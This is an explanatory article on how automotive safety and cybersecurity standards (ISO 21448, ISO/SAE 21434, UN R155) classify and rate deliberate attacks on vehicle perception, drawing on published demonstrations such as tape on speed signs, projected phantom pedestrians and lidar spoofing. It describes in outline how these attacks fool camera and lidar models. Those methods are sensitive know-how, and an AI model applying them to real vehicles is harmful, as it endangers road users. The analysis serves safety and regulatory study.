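# How vehicle safety and cybersecurity rules treat deliberate deception of perception systems

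## What is a perception attack, and how are vehicles regulated?

A perception attack deliberately alters a vehicle's surroundings, or a signal reaching one of its sensors, to make the vehicle misread those surroundings. Tape on a road sign can be enough, as can a projected image or laser pulses that a sensor registers as echoes from an object that isn't there. Such attacks may need no access to the vehicle's internal systems, according to *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021), a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre.

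Vehicle safety rules developed around component failures, and vehicle cybersecurity rules around intrusions into software and networks. Neither obviously covers perception attacks, which can succeed without any intrusion and while every component works as designed. Whether any rule still requires someone to show that a vehicle can withstand such an attack depends on the country and on how much of the driving the vehicle does itself.

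### From sensor to brake pedal

A camera produces a flat image. A neural network, a program trained on labelled examples rather than given explicit rules, draws boxes around the objects in the image and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Radar sends out radio waves and uses their reflections to measure the distance and speed of objects. Fog and rain have little effect on radar, but it captures less detail. Lidar sends out infrared laser pulses and measures distance by timing their echoes. Many pulses at different angles produce a "point cloud", a three-dimensional set of points that another neural network uses to detect objects.

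*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) traces this process through Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo first uses a map to discard points off the road. It sorts the rest into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and computes eight values for each cell, including the number of points and the height of the highest one. A neural network uses these values to estimate the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle. Apollo then groups cells above a threshold (0.5 by default) into objects and tracks them from one frame to the next. Planning software then decides whether to stop, yield or change lanes.

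Each stage treats the output of the stage before it as correct. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of perception attacks, say this trust is why an error in perception can cascade into sudden braking or a collision. But later stages stop many errors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a separate survey of 121 papers, stress that a false reading matters only if it gets through those stages and changes how the vehicle moves. The main obstacle is sensor fusion, which combines data from cameras, radar and lidar. One common form takes the boxes drawn around objects in the camera and lidar data and pairs those that overlap enough. A false object that appears only in the lidar data will make the car brake if the software relies on lidar when the sensors disagree, and may have no effect otherwise.

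Fusion therefore makes an attack harder, but how much harder is uncertain because most of the research that Khan and colleagues reviewed covers attacks on one sensor at a time. Newer work such as *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) coordinates false camera and lidar signals so that the two agree. Some recent vehicles replace much of this chain with a single network that turns images into driving commands, but Zhang and colleagues left such designs out of their survey.

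### Adversarial examples, spoofing, jamming and vandalism

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. For a model $M$ and an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for a changed input $x'$ such that $M(x') \neq y$ or, in a targeted attack, $M(x') = y'$ for a chosen wrong label $y'$. Usually the attacker also wants the size of the change, $\lVert x - x' \rVert$, to be as small as possible so that people won't notice it. On a road, the attacker can't edit the pixels directly and has to alter the object in front of the camera.

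The damage differs in kind from the damage bad weather does. von Twickel (2023), in *Towards Secure AI Systems*, reported a trial audit of a traffic-sign classifier by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time on ordinary images. On 2,580 test images with heavy rain its accuracy fell to about 79%. With computed adversarial changes it fell to 21%. Rain degrades an image without regard to the model, whereas the attacker searches for the change that hurts most. (The office made these changes digitally, which is easier than making them on a street.)

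Sensor spoofing means sending a sensor a false signal that it treats as real. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the sensor cannot easily tell the false signal from the true one because both travel through the same physical channel. Lidar, radar and satellite-navigation receivers are all vulnerable. Jamming drowns out the true signal instead of imitating it. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that one kind of lidar jamming leaves the point cloud close to random noise. The two categories overlap in practice, since researchers often classify jamming as spoofing and noise in the right direction can make a real object vanish. Whether the vehicle detects the interference matters more for safety than this distinction. A car can slow down or hand over to the driver if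 it detects that a sensor is blinded, but it has no reason to take either precaution if it has mistaken a false obstacle for a real one.

Vandalism, such as tearing down a stop sign or painting over it, also deprives human drivers of the sign. If the vandal is not targeting vehicle software, the act is not a perception attack, even if a car misreads the result.

Projected images are hard to place in these categories. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) distinguishes them from computed adversarial examples because a projection creates a plausible feature that people can also see, and exploits what the model is meant to do. A network that labels a picture of a pedestrian "pedestrian" has, in a sense, labeled the picture correctly but is wrong about what is on the road.

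### Three demonstrations

Three cases recur in discussions of the rules: an altered speed-limit sign, a projected image of a person, and false lidar returns.

Researchers at the security company McAfee placed a small piece of black tape on a 35 mph sign. Cameras in two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, read it as 85. The cameras were made by Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems. On a car with the right features, the cruise control began to accelerate towards 85, and the testers braked well before it got there. McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye in the autumn of 2019, and the result became public on 19 February 2020, the date of the report by Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*.

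Retellings of this result tend to leave out its limits. The acceleration seemed to occur only with the first version of the cruise-control feature, and only after the driver double-tapped a lever. A 2020 car with Mobileye's newer camera did not misread the sign, though McAfee called its testing of that car very limited. Mobileye replied, in Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020), that autonomous vehicles would supplement sensing with other sources, such as crowdsourced maps. Before McAfee's test, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported consistent success against a commercial car's sign reader. Later work suggests that cars differ widely. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial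 car models and found that 28 of 30 combinations had no effect, while the other two worked every time.

The projected person comes from *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020). The researchers projected the image of a pedestrian onto a road, and a Tesla Model X on Autopilot braked. When they projected a road sign, a Mobileye 630 driver-assistance unit issued false notifications. They also built a countermeasure, four small neural networks that check an object's light, context, surface and depth, and reported that it caught 99.4% of phantoms without a false alarm. The same six researchers had posted a first version of the paper on 28 January 2020 (Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, 2020), and it appeared at a conference that November. In a follow-up, *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021), they made the Tesla stop by showing a stop sign for half a second in a video advertisement.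 They concluded that the car had relied on its camera even though its depth sensors detected nothing there.

The best-documented early study of false lidar returns is by Cao and colleagues, from November 2019. Earlier researchers had shown that a laser could add false points to a lidar's point cloud. Cao and colleagues tested whether driving software would mistake such points for an obstacle about five metres ahead. At first it did not, because the laser could cover only a narrow angle and the network did not detect an obstacle from the resulting points. Computing where to place the points raised the success rate to 30%, and a better search raised it to about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made one virtual car brake hard and kept another stopped at an intersection after the light turned green.

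No real car braked in that study, and the attackers had full knowledge of the software. Newer lidars also vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats this way of injecting objects. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues instead hid objects from the lidar of a car travelling at 60 km/h, with a success rate of at least 96%. Their removal test with driving software controlling the vehicle took place at 5 km/h on a private road.

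These are demonstrations by researchers. In 2021, Dede and colleagues knew of attacks on vehicle AI only from theory and experiments in laboratories and controlled settings. Most of the studies in Khan and colleagues' 2026 survey still relied on recorded data or simulation. A regulator can reasonably treat this evidence as a reason to wait, or as notice that manufacturers can now foresee the hazard.

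### Driver assistance and automated driving

Both Teslas in these tests had driver assistance, meaning functions that support a driver who remains responsible for watching the road. An automated driving system, or ADS, performs the whole driving task while it is active. The usual scale of automation, from the US-based engineers' association SAE International, runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (automation everywhere). Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and levels 3 to 5 are ADS, although at level 3 a person must still take over on request. At levels 3 and 4, the system works only within its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for, such as motorways in dry weather. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* put both systems that Nassi and colleagues tested at level 2.

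This matters a great deal in law because the manufacturer of a driver assistance system can argue that the driver is the safeguard, and in McAfee's test a person did hit the brakes. That argument is stronger for a car that gains speed over several seconds than for one that brakes without warning in front of a lorry. A vehicle with an ADS may have no driver to act as the safeguard.

### Kinds of rule and who writes them

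A voluntary standard is a document that industry experts agree on and that no company has to follow. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes most of those that matter here, sometimes jointly with SAE. They divide vehicle risk into three fields:

- Functional safety (ISO 26262) is the absence of unreasonable risk from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction.
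- Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF (ISO 21448), is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but whose specification or performance is inadequate.
- Cybersecurity (ISO/SAE 21434) is the protection of a vehicle's electronic systems against deliberate threats.

A perception attack has aspects of both SOTIF and cybersecurity, and how to classify it is disputed. In a 2023 overview, von Twickel described the main automotive safety and security documents as largely lacking AI-specific features.

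Public authorities issue binding regulations. UN Regulations come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), whose working party GRVA prepares the texts on automated driving and cybersecurity. A UN Regulation is binding only in countries that have joined a 1958 agreement and chosen to apply that regulation. The EU makes many UN Regulations compulsory for new vehicles through its own legislation and adds further rules. The United States and China have not joined the 1958 agreement.

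The UN and EU regimes use type approval, in which a public authority certifies before sale that a vehicle type meets the rules. The manufacturer applies to an authority such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, and an accredited test organisation, called a technical service, examines a sample vehicle or the company's processes. The approval then covers every vehicle of that type, and other countries that apply the same UN Regulation accept it. An official could therefore always ask about perception attacks during the approval process, whether or not the rules require it.

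In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards written by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency does not approve models before sale, but it can buy and test cars afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation after 314 complaints that Teslas had braked for no visible reason. The complaints concerned ordinary driving, and the agency identified no collisions, but a projected image of a pedestrian causes the same kind of braking.

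China also checks vehicles before sale. A maker may sell a model only after the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology lists it in an official catalogue. The ministry also oversees the drafting of vehicle standards, which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the national standards administration then issue. Standards with the prefix "GB" are mandatory, and those with "GB/T" are recommendations.

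Consumer ratings have no legal force. Euro NCAP, the best-known programme in Europe, buys cars, tests them and publishes star ratings. A car with no stars can still be sold, but few manufacturers want to advertise one, so the test protocols influence designs well beyond the legal minimum. The protocols could in principle also test how cars respond to deliberate attacks.

A voluntary standard becomes law, or something close to it, when a binding text cites it. The American standard on vehicle lighting incorporates SAE documents by reference, which makes the cited passages compulsory. More often the link is looser. The official guidance on UN Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, refers to ISO/SAE 21434 as help in showing that a manufacturer's processes are adequate. A company may take another route, but then has to persuade the authority that it is as good. In several fields of EU product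 law, a company that follows a standard formally listed by the Commission is presumed to comply. Even where no regulation mentions a standard, a court deciding whether a manufacturer took reasonable care can compare its conduct with the standard its competitors follow.

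## Is a deliberately misleading input a safety problem or a security problem?

A court or authority must know which industry standard applies before it can measure a manufacturer against it. ISO 21448 deals with perception that fails without any fault, and ISO/SAE 21434 deals with attacks. A perception attack fits both descriptions, but it isn't clearly within the scope of either standard.

### What ISO 21448 covers

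ISO (2022) attributes the hazards that SOTIF covers to "functional insufficiencies", which are either gaps in the specification or limits in what the technology can do. ISO's examples include a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it, and a sensor with limited range.

An insufficiency causes trouble only when a specific condition of the driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it. Neither term's definition includes intent. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The insufficiency is the software's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever in the scene led to the mistake.

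The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the specification that the 2022 standard replaced, sets out the aim for each area:

- Area 1 holds the known safe scenarios, and engineers try to enlarge it.
- Area 2 holds the known unsafe scenarios. Engineers shrink it by improving the function or restricting its use.
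- Area 3 holds the unknown unsafe scenarios. Engineers search for these with test drives, simulation and systematic analysis, and each one they find moves to area 2.
- Area 4 holds the unknown safe scenarios, which need no work.

The ISO standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while a level 2 system steers. But ISO does not count deliberate alteration of the system, or any use of it "with the intention to cause harm", as misuse. The standard also excludes "cybersecurity threats" and feature abuse, which is ISO's term for "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use".

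Someone who tapes over a road sign has not altered the vehicle's system and is not using it. The exclusions for misuse and feature abuse therefore don't fit well, and the question becomes whether the tape is a "cybersecurity threat". The standard's list of definitions has no entry for that term. A table in the introduction, which assigns causes of hazardous events to standards, helps a little. Three of its rows could apply:

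- "Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" goes to ISO/SAE 21434.
- Impact from the vehicle's surroundings, including other road users, passive infrastructure and weather, goes to ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and several standards on electrical interference.
- Functional insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence go to ISO 21448.

A road sign is passive infrastructure, and the software that reads it is usually a neural network, so two rows of the table place a sign altered with tape under ISO 21448. The first row places it outside that standard if the tape exploits a *security* vulnerability.

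### What ISO/SAE 21434 covers

ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their components and interfaces. Systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, are not in scope, though manufacturers may consider them. On a narrow reading, a road sign is even more clearly out of scope because it isn't electronic.

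The definitions allow a wider reading. An attack path is a "set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario", which doesn't require the attacker to touch a network or a computer. A weakness is any "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", and it counts as a vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it. A neural network that reads a 35 speed-limit sign as 85 because of a strip of tape has a weakness in this sense.

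The remaining condition is harder to meet. A threat scenario must compromise a property such as the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an "asset", which ISO/SAE defines as an object that has value or contributes to value. In practice, the manufacturer's analysts decide what to list as assets. The taped sign is a threat if they include the integrity of the perception software's output, but they will miss it if they list only software, cryptographic keys and messages on the internal network.

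Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, concluded that neither standard specifically addressed sensor attacks, because ISO 21448 left security out and ISO/SAE 21434 governed the process of managing security risk rather than specific threats. They wrote in March 2021, before the current edition of either standard was published, but the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 still excludes cybersecurity threats.

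### The three cases under both standards

Suppose a mark on a speed-limit sign makes a car misread the limit and accelerate. If the mark is a peeling sticker or careless graffiti, the case belongs to ISO 21448. The sign is the triggering condition, and the misreading reveals a performance insufficiency. If someone made the same mark to fool cars, the standard's exclusion for cybersecurity threats may apply, even though the camera receives the same image and the car accelerates in the same way. ISO 21448 also calls for manufacturers to monitor vehicles in the field, but an engineer who receives a report of a misread sign often can't tell who altered it. The case falls under ISO/SAE 21434 only if the analysts have listed perception as an asset.

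The 2019 specification covers a case similar to the projected pedestrian. Some towns paint an optical illusion of a child running into the road to make drivers slow down. ISO noted that such a drawing can also fool a vision system into detecting an object that doesn't exist, and suggested analysing how the image moves as the car approaches and checking against radar. A projected pedestrian poses the same technical problem, so the same countermeasures should help. A manufacturer that follows the SOTIF process thoroughly may therefore protect its cars against the projection without considering an attacker. The security standard applies less clearly, because the camera has correctly recorded the light that reached it. The integrity of the sensor data is arguably intact, and only the interpretation is wrong.

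An attacker who creates false lidar returns sends a signal into a component of the vehicle and corrupts the data it produces. This is much closer to ordinary hacking, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers it on almost any reading. ISO 21448 arguably covers accidental interference. In 2019 ISO listed interference from other vehicles' radar and lidar among the possible triggers, and advised testing whether radars on different cars jam each other. But chance interference is unlikely to produce the shape of a car five metres ahead. Cao and colleagues had to compute where to place their false points to make Apollo detect an obstacle, so a test for accidental interference could easily miss the attack.

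### The case for treating it as security

One position is that a misleading input is a security problem if it is deliberate, because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and security engineers are the people trained to think about opponents who adapt. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, classified it as a security problem in a 2021 report by Dede and colleagues, which includes fooling a traffic-sign recogniser among the attack scenarios in a chapter on cybersecurity.

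A vehicle cannot detect intent. It has to respond safely to a misleading sign whether or not someone altered it to deceive, and the fix (more training data, a map to check against, a second sensor) is the same in either case. Much of vehicle security consists of authenticating messages and software, but a road sign has no digital signature to check.

Whether an act is deliberate is also a poor guide to whether ISO 21448 covers it. An annex to the 2019 specification lists intentional violations of traffic rules among the causes of misuse, such as a driver leaving the seat. The 2022 edition excludes acts intended to cause harm, but many people who alter signs, including pranksters and the researchers at McAfee, have no such intention.

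### The case for treating it as SOTIF

The opposite position is that a deliberately misleading input is a safety problem because it exploits a weakness in the model. In the introduction to the 2022 standard, ISO names a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input as a typical cause of hazardous behaviour, one particularly relevant to machine learning. An adversarial example exposes this lack of robustness. The perception engineers are responsible for the model and are the only people who can change it.

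This position runs into difficulty over frequency. ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A simplified version of the calculation shows what follows. Let $p(c)$ be the probability that a condition $c$ occurs on the road, $h(c)$ the probability that the vehicle then causes harm, and $s(c)$ the severity of that harm. The total risk is

$$R = \sum_c p(c)\,h(c)\,s(c).$$

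Suppose a pattern of tape fools a car every time but appears by chance once in a billion kilometres. Its contribution to $R$ is tiny, and a SOTIF team could reasonably accept it. An attacker who puts that pattern on a busy road raises $p(c)$ to nearly 1 for every car that passes. The attacker also chooses $c$, and will look for the condition with the largest $h(c)\,s(c)$ within the attacker's means. A low average over ordinary traffic is very weak evidence about that worst case. In the German audit that von Twickel reported, computed changes degraded the classifier far more than heavy rain did.

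A SOTIF team could try to include attackers in $p(c)$ by estimating how often people tamper with signs. But the 2019 specification derives its targets partly from accident statistics and traffic data. Such past data predict tampering poorly, because people can change their behaviour when they learn of a new trick.

SOTIF partly covers deliberately misleading inputs. In 2019 ISO made acceptance depend both on probability and on whether any scenario is systematically unacceptable for a particular vehicle. The example is a structure that always makes the emergency brake engage too hard, which can be unacceptable even if very few cars in the fleet ever encounter it. A sticker that reliably fools a car is a similar case. This reasoning works well for attacks that researchers have published, since publication moves a scenario from the unknown to the known. It gives little protection against a pattern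 that nobody has computed yet, because test drives will almost never encounter it.

### The case for a joint analysis

The third view is that both standards apply and the two teams should work together. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, a 2020 collection of technical notes, argues that a safety case is incomplete and unconvincing if it ignores security. Researchers have proposed several ways to combine safety and security analyses.

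Shimizu and colleagues, most of them at Mitsubishi Electric, extended the SOTIF process to cover attacks. They analyzed an emergency braking system with radar, cameras and lidar, using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for hazards that can arise even when every component works. They wrote five safety constraints, including one that the car must brake within a set time when an object comes within a set distance. They identified 21 control actions that could break a constraint and derived 15 hazard scenarios from them. Finally, they matched the causes of these hazards with 11 types of sensor attack from the research literature, which gave 102 attack scenarios.

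They also built a simulator and tried one of the scenarios in it. A car drove at 25 km/h towards a pedestrian who stepped out from behind stationary vehicles, while a transmitter ahead jammed its radar. The car detected the pedestrian too late and hit them when it used radar alone, but it stopped when the camera was added.

A second experiment better shows why the teams need each other. Tracking software usually requires several detections before it treats an object as real. Requiring nine detections in twelve sensing periods led to more crashes under jamming than requiring two in two, but with the quicker setting the vehicle sometimes braked too early. A team concerned only with ordinary traffic has a reason to prefer the slower setting, because it filters out chance errors, and might not notice that it also makes jamming more dangerous.

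*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) assesses a camera-based perception system using both the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 and threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the method in ISO/SAE 21434 for rating attacks. Lack of robustness appeared in the hazard analysis as a misclassification that causes a crash. It also appeared in the threat analysis as, among other things, a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road, which was rated a high risk. Other weaknesses differed in importance between the two analyses. Implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, had a relatively low safety impact but posed a higher security risk, because an attacker can provoke them on purpose.

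Pavlitska and colleagues assigned the ratings using their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. Their choice of ISO 26262 for the safety half is also questionable, because that standard covers malfunctions, and a fooled network is not malfunctioning as the standard uses the term. SOTIF would have been a more natural choice.

A deeper problem with joint analysis is that the two standards measure risk differently. ISO 21448 uses the probability of harm, whereas ISO/SAE 21434 uses attack feasibility, meaning how easily someone could carry out the attack. These measures can disagree, because an attack may be easy but never attempted. There is no agreed way to convert one into the other, so a joint analysis can produce two ratings for the same road sign altered with tape and leave the manufacturer to choose between them.

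Even a company that follows both standards is not clearly required to analyze safety and security together. ISO/SAE notes that coordination with other disciplines "can support" the analysis of specific risks, but that clause is only informational. ISO lists a 2018 paper on integrating safety and security analysis in the bibliography of ISO 21448, but a bibliography entry is not a requirement.

The strongest of the three positions is still that deliberate deception is both a safety problem and a security problem. The SOTIF process includes ways to find and fix weaknesses in perception but doesn't account for people looking for them, while the security process accounts for a determined attacker but may never examine perception. A manufacturer therefore needs both processes to find out whether its car can handle a road sign altered with tape.

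### When each team leaves it to the other

Because of these exclusions, a deliberately misleading input can easily go unaddressed even when safety and security engineers each follow their own standard. A safety engineer can point to the table row that assigns attacks to ISO/SAE 21434. A security engineer can reply that nobody has broken into any electronic system and that misreading signs is a performance problem.

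*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a machine-learning component that detects pedestrians for an emergency brake. It does not discuss security, on the grounds that SOTIF (ISO 21448) excludes "antagonistic attacks". That is a fair way to limit a research paper, but a manufacturer that did the same would need a second document covering the attacks, and ISO 21448 does not require the safety team to check that one exists.

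A similar problem already arises between functional safety and SOTIF. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes how companies skip the SOTIF analysis of components that ISO 26262 rates "QM" (quality management), meaning they are not safety-critical. The paper examines a level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Under ISO 26262, the feature's unintended activation was rated QM because the driver remains responsible. The SOTIF analysis of the same event found that it could cause severe injuries and required a further assessment of the remaining risk. The example involves no attacker, but it shows how a team can mistake another team's low rating for a finding that the component is safe.

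### The revision of ISO 21448

The boundary between safety and security could move, because ISO is revising *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). ISO changed the standard's status to "to be revised" on 14 October 2025, and the second edition had reached the working-draft stage by 3 July 2026. According to the *Road vehicles* project entry from DIN, the German standards body, the international working group on functional safety is responsible.

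So far, the registered scope for the new edition repeats the 2022 wording, including the exclusion of cybersecurity threats. The drafters can still amend the scope before publication. Even a short definition of "cybersecurity threat" would help if it stated whether the term covers a person who alters a road sign.

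## How is a perception attack rated under ISO/SAE 21434?

Once a security team accepts that an altered road sign is its concern, it can rate the threat using the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) procedure in ISO/SAE 21434. UN Regulation No. 155 makes a risk assessment of the vehicle compulsory for approval. The result depends heavily on which of the standard's three scales the manufacturer uses to rate how easy an attack is. Taping over a speed-limit sign is about as easy as an attack can be on one scale, but on the other two it can fall into the hardest category, along with attacks that require someone to open up the car's electronics.

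### What the team is protecting

A TARA starts with an "item", which ISO/SAE 21434 defines as one or more components that implement a vehicle-level function, such as braking. The team describes the item's boundary, functions, preliminary architecture and operational environment (Mohamed, Aslan and Arafa, *Securing Smart Vehicles*, 2025). For a cruise control that adopts whatever speed limit its camera reads, the item consists of the camera, the processor that runs the neural network, and the link to the cruise control. The speed limit sign is outside the item's boundary, so it can appear only in the description of the operational environment.

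Next, the team lists the assets and the properties of each that need protection. The relevant entry is the integrity of the detected speed limit for the altered sign, and the integrity of the point cloud for false lidar returns. There is some precedent for such entries. *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, a study by Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues for a French research project, includes sensor data among the assets of an automated vehicle and gives integrity as its security need. Pavlitska and colleagues also treat the neural network's behaviour and outputs as assets.

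The team then writes damage scenarios, which describe harm to road users, and threat scenarios, which describe the loss of a cybersecurity property that leads to the harm. Here the damage is a collision after the car speeds up to 85 mph on a 35 mph road. The threat is that the detected limit loses its integrity and the cruise control acts on it. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, advise keeping the attacker's technique out of the threat scenario, so the tape belongs in the attack path. One threat scenario can have many attack paths, which here include tape, a projector, and malicious software in the camera unit.

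A team can easily miss attack paths that enter through a camera's lens. The worked example in the standard concerns headlamps that dip automatically when a camera detects an oncoming car. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, reproduce two attack paths from it. In one, the attacker breaks in over Bluetooth and sends a false command that turns the lamps off at night. In the other, the attacker goes through the diagnostic connector and the driver's phone, then floods the network so that the lamps stay dipped. Neither path involves shining a light at the camera, though that might well keep the lamps dipped too.

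### How bad the damage would be

Each damage scenario gets an impact rating of negligible, moderate, major or severe in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The safety levels come from ISO 26262. Breier and Hou stress that the rating should reflect the consequence and not how sophisticated the technique is, so an attack using tape gets the same impact rating as one using a laser if the consequence is the same.

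A team could reasonably rate the altered sign's safety impact as severe, because a collision at 85 mph is likely to kill someone, but a manufacturer that counts on the driver to brake will argue for a lower rating. The sign's financial and operational impacts might be moderate, and its privacy impact is negligible. For false lidar returns that make a car brake hard in traffic, a safety rating of major is plausible, though a lorry close behind would justify severe.

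### Three scales for feasibility

Provisions in the standard are requirements, recommendations or permissions. Every attack path must receive a feasibility rating of high, medium, low or very low. But *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) points out that the standard uses "should" for the choice among three rating approaches, which makes it a recommendation. The scoring values in Annex G, the impact guidelines in Annex F and the worked examples in Annex H are all informative, meaning they are not binding. A company can therefore change the numbers, or devise its own scale, and still follow the standard.

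The first approach, attack potential, measures the effort an attacker needs. It comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The team scores five factors and adds them up. Breier and Hou and Mohamed and colleagues reproduce the same example values:

| Factor | Levels and values |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day (0), 1 week (1), 1 month (4), 6 months (17), longer (19) |
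| Specialist expertise | layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), multiple experts (8) |
| Knowledge of the item | public (0), restricted (3), confidential (7), strictly confidential (11) |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10) |
| Equipment | standard (0), specialized (4), bespoke (7), multiple bespoke (9) |

A sum of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out.

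The second approach uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general scale for flaws in IT systems. It multiplies four numbers, for the attack vector $V$, the complexity of the attack $C$, the privileges the attacker needs $P$ and the involvement of a user $U$:

$$E = 8.22 \cdot V \cdot C \cdot P \cdot U$$

An $E$ of 1.05 or less means very low feasibility. For a physical attack, $V$ is 0.20 and the product of the other three numbers is at most $0.77 \cdot 0.85 \cdot 0.85 = 0.556$. Breier and Hou conclude that $E$ can never exceed 0.91 for such an attack, so its feasibility is always rated very low. $E$ can reach 3.89 for an attack over a network.

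The third approach rates feasibility by attack vector alone. Network access is rated high, adjacent access (such as short-range radio) medium, local access low and physical access very low. This is quick, which helps early in a design when nobody knows how long an attack would take, but it leaves out the factors that make a roadside sticker attack easy.

### The two attacks in numbers

How long an attack takes depends on whether someone has already developed the method. Breier and Hou distinguish the first attacker, who has to discover the method, from a follower, who copies it from a publication. The scores below apply that distinction to the two perception attacks. They are illustrative, and another team could justify different scores.

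| Attack and attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sign, first attacker | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low |
| Altered sign, follower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |
| False lidar returns, first attacker | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 31 | Very low |
| False lidar returns, follower | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium |

A follower who alters a sign needs a roll of tape, a photograph of McAfee's sign and a few minutes unobserved. A follower who attacks a lidar needs specialized equipment, some skill with it, and a place from which to aim at a moving car. Both lidar rows assume that the driving software is public, as Apollo's is. If it were confidential, the lidar follower's sum would rise from 15 to 22 and the feasibility would drop to low. Breier and Hou would be wary of lowering the rating for that reason, at least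 in the hardware attacks they study, because they count knowledge as public unless there is evidence that an attacker cannot recover it from a purchased unit.

The results also depend on the scale. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), which works from ISO/IEC 18045, gives 10 points instead of 17 for an attack that takes up to six months. With that value, the first attacker targeting the sign scores 17, which makes the feasibility medium.

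If the team classes both attacks as physical under CVSS, the sign attack scores 0.91 because it is simple and needs no privileges or user involvement. The lidar attack scores 0.52 because it is more complex. Both attacks therefore rate as very low feasibility, and the attack-vector approach gives the same rating.

The last calculation turns impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. Marques and colleagues reproduce the example matrix in the standard:

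| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a severe impact, the altered sign has a risk value of 5 if the team uses attack potential and assumes a follower, but 2 if the team uses CVSS or the attack vector. The value for the false lidar returns, with a major impact, ranges from 3 to 1. The car, the sign and the attacker are the same in each case, and the standard offers all of these approaches.

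### Is tape on a sign a physical attack?

These very low ratings depend on the label "physical", which is debatable. Breier and Hou are concerned with attackers who have physical access to a car's electronics. But someone who tapes over a sign never touches the car, and someone with a laser may be many metres away. Marques and colleagues explain that the attack-vector approach rates an attack as more feasible the more remote the attacker can be, logically or physically. By that reasoning, a laser pulse is similar to a short-range radio signal, and "adjacent" would be the better label. Feasibility would then be medium, and the risk value for the lidar attack would be 3.

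The sign is harder to classify because the categories come from IT security, where an attacker has to gain some form of access to a system. A sign is simply placed in public, where every passing camera can see it. A team that treats this as adjacent access gets a risk value of 4, while one that considers that the attacker has to go out and handle a physical object gets 2.

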